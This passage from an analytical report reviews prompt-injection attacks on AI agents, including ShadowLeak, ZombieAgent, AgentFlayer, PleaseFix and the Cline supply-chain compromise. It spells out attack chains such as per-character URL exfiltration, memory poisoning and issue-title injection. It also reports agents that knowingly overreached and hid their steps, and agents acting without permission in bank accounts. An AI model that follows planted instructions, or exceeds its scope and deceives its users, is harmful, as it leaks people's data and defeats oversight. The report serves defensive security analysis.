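The rate also applies only to the refined version of Radware's attack, and it leaves out earlier failures that a count of all attempts, like the one in the Arena, would have included. Radware reports that the agent refused a direct request to send personal data, and refused again when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. Later versions of the attack sometimes got the agent to open the address, but often without the data. Radware learned from each failure because it could watch the agent in its own account, and ChatGPT displayed parts of the model's reasoning at the time.

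For a stranger's mailbox, the chance of a leak also depends on steps that Radware arranged in advance:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{delivered}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{delivered}) \times P(\text{leak} \mid \text{read})$$

Radware's test provides evidence only for how often the attack works once the agent reads the planted email. Even if that rate is 100%, the attack succeeds against just 18% of recipients if 90% of the emails get past the spam filter and 20% of recipients ask their agent for something that makes it read the message (both figures are invented for illustration). In Radware's example, the user asked about the subject of the planted email on the day it arrived. A user who asked for a report on last year's tax receipts might never have triggered the attack.

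Radware tested the method on Gmail and says it would work through any data connector, including file stores, calendars and team chats. This is plausible because they can all hold text written by outsiders, but each service formats and filters that text differently.

### ZombieAgent and the limits of a repair

OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from changing a web address before opening it, so the agent could no longer add a name to the address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this within weeks. The attacker's email supplied a set of finished addresses, each standing for one letter or digit. The agent opened them unchanged, in the order that spelled out the data, and the attacker could read the data from the sequence of visits. Ayush Paul's later attack on Claude also used the agent's choice of links to carry information.

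This channel carries one character per request, so copying a 3,000-character email takes 3,000 requests. The repair made it harder to copy whole documents, but a six-digit login code still takes only six requests.

Radware also made the compromise persist across chats. When the user gave ChatGPT a file from the attacker, instructions in the file added two rules to ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT was to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user wrote something, and to store any sensitive information she shared. OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connectors by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read the rule from memory first and then open the mailbox. Once the rules were in memory, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering the user. Radware also altered a medical history that ChatGPT had stored, which led ChatGPT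 to give misleading medical advice.

In a further version, the agent sent the attacker email addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server mailed the same planted message to each of them. Because the agent sent no mail, withdrawing its permission to send would not stop this form of spread. The new victims receive the message from an unknown server rather than from someone they know, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Radware demonstrated the technique but doesn't report that it spread through a real organization.

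Bugcrowd reproduced the ZombieAgent attack on 30 September 2025, four days after the first report, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware says that the email version works without any user action beyond normal conversation, while the lasting version, which takes over memory, is not zero-click because the user must share the attacker's file once.

### AgentFlayer and the meanings of "zero-click"

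AgentFlayer is a collection of attacks that the agent-security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists six targets: ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building company agents), Salesforce Einstein, Google Gemini and the coding assistant Cursor.

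The attacks have different entries and consequences:

- In ChatGPT, planted instructions reached data in a linked Google Drive. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* says that the attacker needed only the victim's email address to begin. According to Radware, the data left when the user's interface displayed content such as an image, as in EchoLeak.
- In Cursor, the entry was a ticket in Jira, a service where teams record faults and tasks. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* says the ticket could make the agent send out secrets from the code project or from the developer's computer.
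- In Copilot Studio, an outsider triggered a company's agent from a distance and extracted customer records.

The collection's main contribution is its breadth. The same kind of attack chain appeared in products from five companies, which points to a shared weakness rather than an oversight by one engineering team. Each product had its own connectors and settings, though, so the owner of a Gmail account can learn little from an attack on a coding assistant that reads tickets.

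AgentFlayer also shows how loosely people use "zero-click". *Pwn the Enterprise*, which accompanied the Black Hat talk, calls an attack "0click" if the user can do nothing tangible to protect herself, and "1click" if she has to make one mistake, such as following a link. By that definition, an attack can be zero-click even if the user starts the agent. Zenity also says that several of its attacks needed no user action at all, which is a stronger claim and fits agents that run whenever a ticket or email comes in.

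Radware's press release on ShadowLeak (2025) said that the attack worked without "any clicks, prompts or visible signs", but in step 3 of Radware's technical account, the user types a prompt. "Zero-click" is still a fair name, because the attack needs no action beyond ordinary use of the agent. A user who had connected Gmail but never asked the agent for anything involving her mail would not have triggered it.

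### PleaseFix and agents in a logged-in browser

An agentic browser, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, clicks and types for its user on any website. The user is often already logged in, so the browser needs no separate connector for each service. Zenity calls its attacks on these browsers PleaseFix.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with a normal-looking agenda and, far below it, instructions for the agent. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent follows the instructions to a website that describes searching the user's computer as a step in accepting it. The agent opens local folders, finds and reads a file of passwords, and sends out the contents by loading a web address that includes them. The passwords in the file were invented. In one run a warning appeared after the data had been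 sent, and in another, where the agent worked in the background, there was no warning.

The researchers used one Google account as attacker and another as victim, and kept rewriting the invitation until it worked reliably with many ordinary requests. A criminal gets no feedback from a stranger's agent, but could prepare in the same way by buying access to the same product and practising on himself. The victim may then receive only the final, tested version. Zenity Labs notes that this practice creates conspicuous activity, which gives the vendor a chance to spot the attacker.

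Perplexity reproduced the attack and rated it critical. Its first fix, in January 2026, blocked the agent from opening local files, but within four days Zenity Labs found another form of file address that still worked. Perplexity blocked that too, and Zenity Labs confirmed the fix on 13 February, 114 days after reporting the attack. The final block is a hard boundary, meaning that ordinary program code stops the agent from opening local files regardless of the model's output. Perplexity also made confirmation prompts more frequent, which Zenity Labs calls a soft boundary.

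In a related attack, Comet took over an account with the password manager 1Password. The Decoder reports that Perplexity and 1Password issued fixes, but that users have to turn some of them on, which left the default configuration exposed.

In August 2026 Zenity published attacks on other browsers. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attack on Atlas began with a comment on the social network X. When a user asked Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the agent sent phishing messages to all her WhatsApp contacts. In another version, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

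Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, started with an email and a request to summarize recent messages. Zenity extracted the contents of the inbox and shared the victim's Google Drive files with its own account. It also took over Slack and X accounts by starting a login or password reset and having the agent pass on the codes that arrived in Gmail.

Zenity had reported these attacks in December 2025 and January 2026, and according to SecurityWeek they were still unpatched in August. OpenAI acknowledged the report it received. Anthropic classed the findings as "informative", which usually means a report is useful but doesn't require a fix.

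The disagreement is partly about what counts as a flaw. Web browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading or controlling another. An agent that works across all the user's open tabs can take an instruction from one site and act on it in another, and customers want it to work across sites. Zenity's co-founder, Bargury (2026), himself calls such features "design choices, not vulnerabilities" in the talk *PleaseFix*. Perplexity could block local files with little loss to users because few need their browser agent to open them. OpenAI can't block actions on other websites without removing much of what Atlas is for. It could require approval for each purchase or message, but the user studies found weaknesses in that approach.

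The published text may also fail against a browser described as "unpatched", since a newer model could refuse it even if the browser hasn't changed. Anthropic has since released models that do much better in browser tests. Neither SecurityWeek nor CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* gives a success rate on a current model.

### How the cases compare

| Attack | What the user does | Access needed | Confirmation outside the research team | Known use by attackers | Repair |
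|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asks Copilot a work question | Default settings | Microsoft | None; Microsoft says no customers were affected | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Asks for research on her email | Gmail connected, web search on | OpenAI acknowledged it | None reported | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, email version | Makes a request involving Gmail | Gmail connected | Bugcrowd | None reported by Radware | 16 December 2025 |
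| ZombieAgent, memory version | Shares the attacker's file once | Gmail connected, memory on (the default) | Bugcrowd confirmed the report as a whole | None reported by Radware | 16 December 2025 |
| AgentFlayer | Nothing in some cases, one mistake in others | Connectors to files, tickets or customer data | Differs by product | None known | Differs by product |
| PleaseFix on Comet | Asks the agent to accept a meeting | Local file access, which the browser had by default | Perplexity | None reported | 13 February 2026 |
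| PleaseFix on Atlas and Claude in Chrome | Asks for a newsletter sign-up or an email summary | Logged-in accounts | OpenAI acknowledged its report; Anthropic called its own informative | None reported | Unpatched in August 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | Adds the attacker's document and asks for an analysis | Folder connected | Rehberger had reported the weakness earlier | None known | Open at publication |

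Only AgentFlayer includes attacks that Zenity says needed no user action. In the other cases, a request from the user started the agent, and most of those requests were routine. Advice to be careful about links would not have helped a user who asked for a summary of her mail. It might have helped in the Cowork case and in the memory version of ZombieAgent, where the user had to give the agent the attacker's file.

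No attack in the table required the user to switch off a safety feature. Connecting Gmail is a choice, but it is the product's intended use and not reckless, so the access column is less reassuring than it may seem.

The column on use by attackers is the least reliable. "None reported" may mean that no attacks occurred, or that nobody checked the logs that would show them. Secondary sources also sometimes overreport attacks. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that data theft "had already occurred" before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated, and Radware's disclosure reports no such theft. Most likely, the AI-generated text misreports the researchers' demonstration as a real theft.

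### The interests behind the disclosures

Most of these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. In its accounts of ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, Radware invites readers to try its agent-protection product. Ravia ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails. *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity's version of the Comet disclosure, has a section on how Zenity secures agents. CTech reports that Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its August 2026 presentation. The companies also seek publicity for their findings. Aim, for example, gave Fortune the EchoLeak story in advance (Goldman, 2025).

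The security companies' commercial interest doesn't make the attacks false. Microsoft had no reason to confirm an invented flaw in its own product, and Perplexity is unlikely to have spent weeks repairing one. That interest has more influence on the companies' choice of words and examples. A security company gains from calling its attack the first, reporting only the polished version's success rate, and claiming that a result in Gmail applies to every connector. It also gains from publishing its successes and leaving out the products that resisted. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* is unusual among these disclosures in crediting its target with real resistance. It says OpenAI built Atlas to refuse most of the access to files and local services that other agentic browsers allowed.

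A vendor benefits from saying that nobody exploited a flaw, and it often holds the only logs that could disprove that claim. It also benefits from classifying an expensive problem as intended behaviour.

Because of this selection, the disclosures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. Ten published attacks could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. They are much stronger evidence that an attack is possible, because one confirmed success shows that a product's filters, permissions and address lists all failed to stop it. Researchers have now shown this for silent copying of mail and files in several companies' products. The best case here for lasting compromise is ZombieAgent, and for unauthorized purchases it is Zenity's attack on Atlas, which OpenAI acknowledged but which rests on Zenity's own demonstration.

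EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Comet file theft no longer work as published, so they are poor evidence that Copilot, ChatGPT or Comet has the same vulnerability today. But OpenAI's repair of ShadowLeak lasted less than two months before Radware reported a way around it, and Perplexity's first repair of Comet lasted four days. Both repairs closed one route for the data but left the agent following planted instructions. A buyer can better judge whether a repair will hold by asking whether it removes the agent's access in program code or relies on the model to detect the next attack.

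## Measurements of attacks and agent behaviour in the field

Researchers have shown what can go wrong in published attacks on live products. Security teams search the open web for planted instructions to find out whether anyone else is attempting such attacks. Other organisations collect reports of agents that misbehaved, and banks have begun to notice agents in their customers' accounts.

### Google's scan of the public web

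In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs, forums and their comment sections.

Most pages that contain the wording of an injection are harmless, because security writers quote the same phrases when they explain the attack. Google therefore filtered the pages in stages:

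1. A program looked for well-known injection phrases, such as those that tell an AI to ignore its instructions.
2. Google's model Gemini classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

Much of what remained was not an attempt to steal or destroy anything. Some people played pranks, such as telling an AI to tweet like a bird. Others asked AIs to include useful context when summarising their pages. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors, in one case with text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

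Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious. The first kind attempted exfiltration, with some pages telling an AI to collect credentials and email them to an address, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Google found only a small number of these, and few if any used the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The second kind told an AI to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to work. Most of those responsible seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

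Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google gives no totals, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. If Google counted pages, a few site owners could also have caused much of the increase by adding the same text to every page they run. Google predicts that attacks will become more frequent and sophisticated, which is plausible as agents gain more access.

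### How rare planted instructions are

Google's report leaves out how common the injections are. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give an estimate based on about half of the October 2025 snapshot. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases, reviewed the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages:

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{124{,}000}$$

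This is a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses unusual wording and other languages. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). One template, a request for an AI to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

The figure also doesn't measure the chance that an agent encounters an injection, because agents don't visit pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, where agents probably do much of their reading. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates than other kinds of site, even among some popular domains.

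Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted the injections by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or fill its output with nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop an AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
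| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to extract data targeted the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and four targeted other secrets. This sample therefore contains almost no silent copying of mail and files, which researchers have demonstrated in several companies' products. One likely reason is that an attacker who wants a particular person's mail can send the attack to that person by email.

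Khodayari and colleagues traced only pages that still had an injection in October 2025. Of those with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then. Because the sample was limited to these pages, the result doesn't contradict the growth that Google reports.

### Why a planted instruction is only an attempt

Both scans counted text on web pages. That text can cause harm only if an agent opens the page, its software passes the text to the model, the model follows the instruction, and the agent has permission for the action. Google found planted text and reported no hijacked agent, but AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

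Many injections probably never reach a model. About half of those Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, technical information a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the text of the page doesn't get the headers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models follow injected instructions when they do receive them. They took 100 different injections from their collection and had 13 models summarize the pages containing them, each in four formats, which gave 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 0.2% when they received the full server response, including the headers. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, so the model is more likely to treat the passage as part of the page.

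About a quarter of the runs with full responses ended in an error, mainly because the input was too long for the model, so the low rate for full responses is less reassuring than it looks. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The models only had to write summaries, so the test didn't measure how often an agent with access to a mailbox would send something out. The texts were mostly crude, unlike the tailored attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

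Neither scan covered mailboxes, private documents, calendars or company chats. This is a serious gap, because EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both began with an email and the attack on Comet with a calendar invitation. Common Crawl also misses most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google has left injections on social media for a separate study. A website could also show planted text only to AI agents and serve the archive a harmless page. The scans are therefore mildly reassuring about agents that browse the web but provide almost no information about agents that read mail.

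Laboratory results can't fill this gap. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* calls indirect prompt injection a "field-deployed threat", but the experiment used a single email summarizer without safeguards. It shows that such a summarizer is vulnerable, but doesn't measure how many people receive emails containing these attacks.

### What Forcepoint and Unit 42 found

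The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the company found by searching for similar phrases. One told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another told them to delete what looks like a backup folder. Others were closer to pranks, such as one that asked for a poem about corn. A page that asked for a secret key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so its author may have been setting a puzzle.

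Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but doesn't describe any agent that carried one out. Sewani also argues that shared wording on several sites points to organized tooling. This is possible, but people probably copy well-known phrases from each other. In the larger study, Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and the most common one only asked for random numbers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

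In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a clearer case of criminal intent. A web page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments, and hidden text on the page told AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. The page's author had an obvious financial motive, but Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) states that the team knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use.

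Unit 42 describes 12 cases and rates their severity from low to critical. It had little information about which attacks work, so it rated them by what the attacker wanted to achieve. A "critical" case would therefore be very damaging if an agent with the right permissions followed its instructions, but it may be only a line in a website's footer.

Data destruction accounted for 14.2% of the intents in Unit 42's data. Injected commands, such as those to delete files or database tables, made up about 1% of the collection by Khodayari and colleagues. The two teams used different categories, and Unit 42 drew on its own internet telemetry instead of a general archive, so neither percentage describes the web as a whole. The two security companies' lists both include the page with the request for $5,000, so adding the lists together would count it twice. Both companies sell protection against these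 attacks, but anyone can check that the text was on the pages.

### METR's collection of agent incidents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects cases in which agents themselves went against their users' wishes. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such cases. Mint gives the same number for May 2026, as does The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

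METR counts a case only if the agent deliberately took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It excludes tests that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour, but includes ordinary capability tests in which the behaviour appeared.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
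| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR believes most of the 24 published incidents happened in real use. Mint's article doesn't mention that 18 of the 44 came from METR's tests, so a reader could easily mistake all 44 for accidents that happened to customers.

The number also depends on which incidents METR chose to include. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic accounts for almost half of the collection because its system cards describe incidents in detail. A company that published nothing would have added no incidents, even if its agents behaved badly.

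METR (2026) scores each incident for overreach, defined as how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, and for deception, defined as the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. This definition of overreach excludes honest mistakes, which the usual sense of the word includes.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is more reassuring for a company that keeps and reads such logs than for a user who sees only a summary.

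METR's collection would probably not include an agent that had erased its traces, though, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents. Its severity scores also deserve some caution. People set the broad levels, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored the incidents within each level, and seven of those incidents come from that model's own system card.

METR gathered the cases for a study of risks from agents used inside AI companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The cases are therefore a better guide to how agents behave inside the companies that develop them than to how they handle a shopkeeper's mail and payments.

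### Agents in bank accounts

Banks can observe agents in everyday use, though only from the outside. In October 2026 the news outlet Axios reported that unauthorized AI agents were accessing customers' accounts at US banks. An agent can be unauthorized even if the customer gave it the password, because most banks require customers to log in themselves. According to Mother Jones's summary of the report, the activity typically begins after a user has given an assistant permission and login details. Meta's agent Muse, for example, connects through Plaid, a service that shares financial data with other apps.

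Axios also reported a more serious claim, that some agents had acted independently of their users' instructions, for example by contacting call centres without specific permission. According to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, this claim comes from unnamed sources at the banks.

Even a bank finds it hard to verify that an agent acted on its own, because it receives a login and a series of requests but not the customer's instructions to the agent. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell different agents apart, and to tell whether an agent is acting for the customer or has "gone rogue". A bank that can't tell whether an agent has gone rogue also can't count how many have. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents on financial platforms, but this is not a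 measured count.

Several banks have blocked outside agents or are trying to limit them to read-only access. Read-only access prevents an agent from moving money through the account but still exposes the customer's balance and transactions. Engadget says customers would be unlikely to recover money an agent lost, because US law would treat giving the agent access as a voluntary act. It also says there have been few stories so far of agents causing financial disasters.

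### Why these sources don't give an incident rate

A rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of agent sessions in which one could have occurred. Suppose that people run *N* sessions, that a share *r* of them end in an incident, and that someone detects and reports a share *d* of those incidents. The number of known incidents *C* is then

$$C = N \times r \times d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{C}{N \times d}$$

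None of the sources above gives *N*, the number of sessions, or *d*, the share of incidents that are reported. Suppose 50 incidents are known. If there were 10 billion sessions and half of all incidents were reported, the rate would be one incident per 100 million sessions. If there were 10 million sessions and 1% of incidents were reported, it would be one per 2,000, which is 50,000 times as high.

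Some harms are reported more often than others, because users are more likely to notice a strange payment or a deleted folder than a copied mailbox. Incident collections will therefore underrepresent silent copying relative to deletions and unwanted purchases, so a short list of known leaks is weak evidence that leaks are rare.

The public AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026, but not all of them describe events from those months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). An increase in records may therefore reflect more reporting rather than more harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds that incident reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Without these, it can be impossible to tell whether an agent was attacked or exceeded its authority without being attacked.

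Collections also differ in what they count. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security company Enkrypt AI, records researchers' demonstrations but never counts them as harm. METR's 44 cases include some from its own tests in which nobody outside METR lost anything. Adding the totals of such collections together would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

When surveys ask organisations whether they have had an incident, the results depend on how many sessions each organisation runs as well as on the risk per session. If one session in a million goes wrong, a firm with 1,000 sessions a year has a 0.1% chance of at least one incident, and a firm with a million sessions has a 63% chance. A survey of large firms would therefore give a much higher figure than a survey of small ones, even though each session is equally risky. The result also depends on whether a blocked attempt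 counts as an incident, whether the respondent would know about an incident, and whether the survey's sponsor sells a product meant to address the problem.

The companies that run agents could produce a better estimate, because they know the total number of sessions and could examine a random sample. If reviewers checked 100,000 sessions and found no incident, the true rate would probably be below about one in 33,000 (95% confidence). Reviewers would have to check the agents' tool calls as well as their final answers, and customers would have to accept that someone may read their mail. The review would still miss thefts in which the attacker uses a stolen token without involving the agent. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to track incidents systematically.

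## Incidents caused by attackers

There is no reliable incident rate, so individual cases best show what real attackers do with an agent's access. The fullest public account concerns Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In February 2026, someone published an altered version of its command-line program that also installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who had meant to install only Cline.

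### From a bug report to a software release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a Claude-based agent to sort GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can file. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine that hosted it.

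The agent had little authority of its own. It could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code or see the credentials for publishing releases. The way to those credentials led through a build cache, a store of downloaded components that GitHub keeps so that automated jobs don't have to fetch them again. Cline's triage job and its nightly release job shared one cache, which made the following attack possible:

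1. The attacker opens an issue whose title contains an instruction for the agent.
2. The agent follows the instruction and runs the attacker's program.
3. The program pushes genuine components out of the cache and puts altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly release job loads the altered components, which run with that job's privileges.
5. They send the publishing credentials to the attacker.
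6. The attacker publishes a package in Cline's name.

Withholding publishing credentials from the triage agent, the obvious precaution against corrupted releases, was therefore not enough, because the agent could write to a cache that a more privileged job later used. A permission graph of the project would have needed to show this connection. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, says that people often misunderstand how GitHub shares the cache.

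According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), the triage agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It still followed the planted instruction to install a package in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project, though he doesn't say how many tests there were. The setup probably explains much of the difference from the Arena results. Cline's software inserted the issue title directly into the agent's instructions, whereas the Arena's attackers had to write in outside material that the agent read during its work. Installing a package is also an ordinary step for a coding agent.

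### Eight weeks from flaw to release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried to reach the company three more times, then published his findings on 9 February, 50 days after the flaw appeared. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes.

Cline then replaced its credentials, but its maintainers deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install the command-line program. The exposed token stayed active. The maintainers checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, and concluded that they had finished.

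On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and found no unauthorized releases. The npm credentials did work, but Rizwan says the OpenVSX token had already stopped working.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a forgotten npm token to publish an altered version of Cline's package, numbered 2.3.0. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later, at 11:23, and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30.

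The security company StepSecurity had noticed the package within 14 minutes. Earlier releases came from an automated process with cryptographic proof of their origin (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). This one came from an ordinary user account and had no such proof, so it looked suspicious even before anyone examined its contents.

Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. The automated process that builds each release now authorizes its publication, so a mistake in replacing credentials can't leave an old npm token working. The company also removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials, which closes the route Khan found even if another agent follows a planted instruction.

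### The confirmed facts and the inferences

The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), confirms the stolen token, the altered file and the eight-hour window, but doesn't explain how the token was obtained. Rizwan presents the triage agent's flaw as the cause, but describes planting the instruction and tampering with the cache as things an attacker could do, and publishes no logs of either.

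Khan found traces of the cache tampering in public records of Cline's nightly jobs. Several jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a distinctive way that matched a tool he had published for such attacks. He concludes that someone altered the cache, but says it is unclear whether they got in through the triage agent.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) identifies a likely entry point. Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January (27 January in US time zones). The issue's title copied the instruction Khan had used in tests on a public copy of the project. The owner of the account that opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

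The same account had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic a day earlier. Because New Relic had invited people to look for flaws in that project, Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter. That fits the harmless change to Cline's package, but it doesn't prove who published the package three weeks later. The person who opened the issue could have shared the token, or someone else could have stolen it.

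| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The triage agent was open to planted instructions | Cline's post-mortem and Khan's tests on a copy | Confirmed |
| Someone tried this on Cline's real project | Deleted issue that Bargury recovered | Well supported |
| Someone altered the shared cache | Failed nightly jobs that Khan examined | Probable |
| The npm token left by this route | Timing and the earlier steps | Probable, with no published log |
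| Someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Advisory and post-mortem | Confirmed |
| One person carried out the whole attack | Bargury's reconstruction | Unproven |

Willison (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw Khan reported, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that no one had publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. The planted instruction is by far the most likely start of the attack, since the copied title, the failed jobs and the later release are all consistent with it. But a count of confirmed prompt injections should list the Cline incident as probable.

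### About 4,000 downloads

StepSecurity reported approximately 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Socket, another security company, put the package's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. In an average eight-hour period, that would be

$$90{,}000 \times \frac{8}{7 \times 24} \approx 4{,}300$$

The reported figure is therefore close to the package's normal traffic, which includes downloads that never reach a developer's computer. Automated build systems fetch packages repeatedly, and security companies download them for inspection. One download can also serve several computers if a company keeps its own copy. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft saw an increase in OpenClaw installs, so some installations did take place. Nobody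 has published a count of affected computers.

The attacker could have done much more damage with a command-line package that stole passwords, keys and source code from everyone who installed it. Until 9 February, the attacker could also have stolen the credentials for Cline's editor extension. That extension had passed five million installs, and many editors update extensions automatically. The maintainers published test and production versions under the same identity, so the credentials for nightly test releases would have been enough to publish a malicious production version.

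The attacker left the program itself unchanged and added one installation command. Rizwan reports no theft of user data, and Cline's audit found no unauthorized release of the editor extension.

Sources disagree on whether the package was harmless. Rizwan says OpenClaw poses no security risk, while Likhith calls it dangerous to install without consent because it can run commands, read files and stay active after the user removes Cline. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in older OpenClaw versions, but the altered package installed the latest version, which should have included the fix. Neither reports that the attacker sent commands to any of these installations. The developers still ended up with a powerful agent they hadn't asked for, and users who don't know about an agent won't update or restrict it.

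### Salesloft Drift: theft without deceiving a model

In August 2025, attackers abused the connections to other services of Drift, a chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft, without giving the agent any instructions. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests.

Salesloft held the access tokens that connected its Drift app to customers' Salesforce accounts. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) notes that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app. But the safety of their Salesforce data also depended on the security of Salesloft's cloud account.

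According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took Drift customers' tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

Salesloft initially understated the reach of the attack by saying that customers who had not connected Salesforce were unaffected. Google's investigators confirmed on 28 August that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The software company Elastic found that one of its mailboxes had been exposed in this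 way, although its Salesforce data was not affected.

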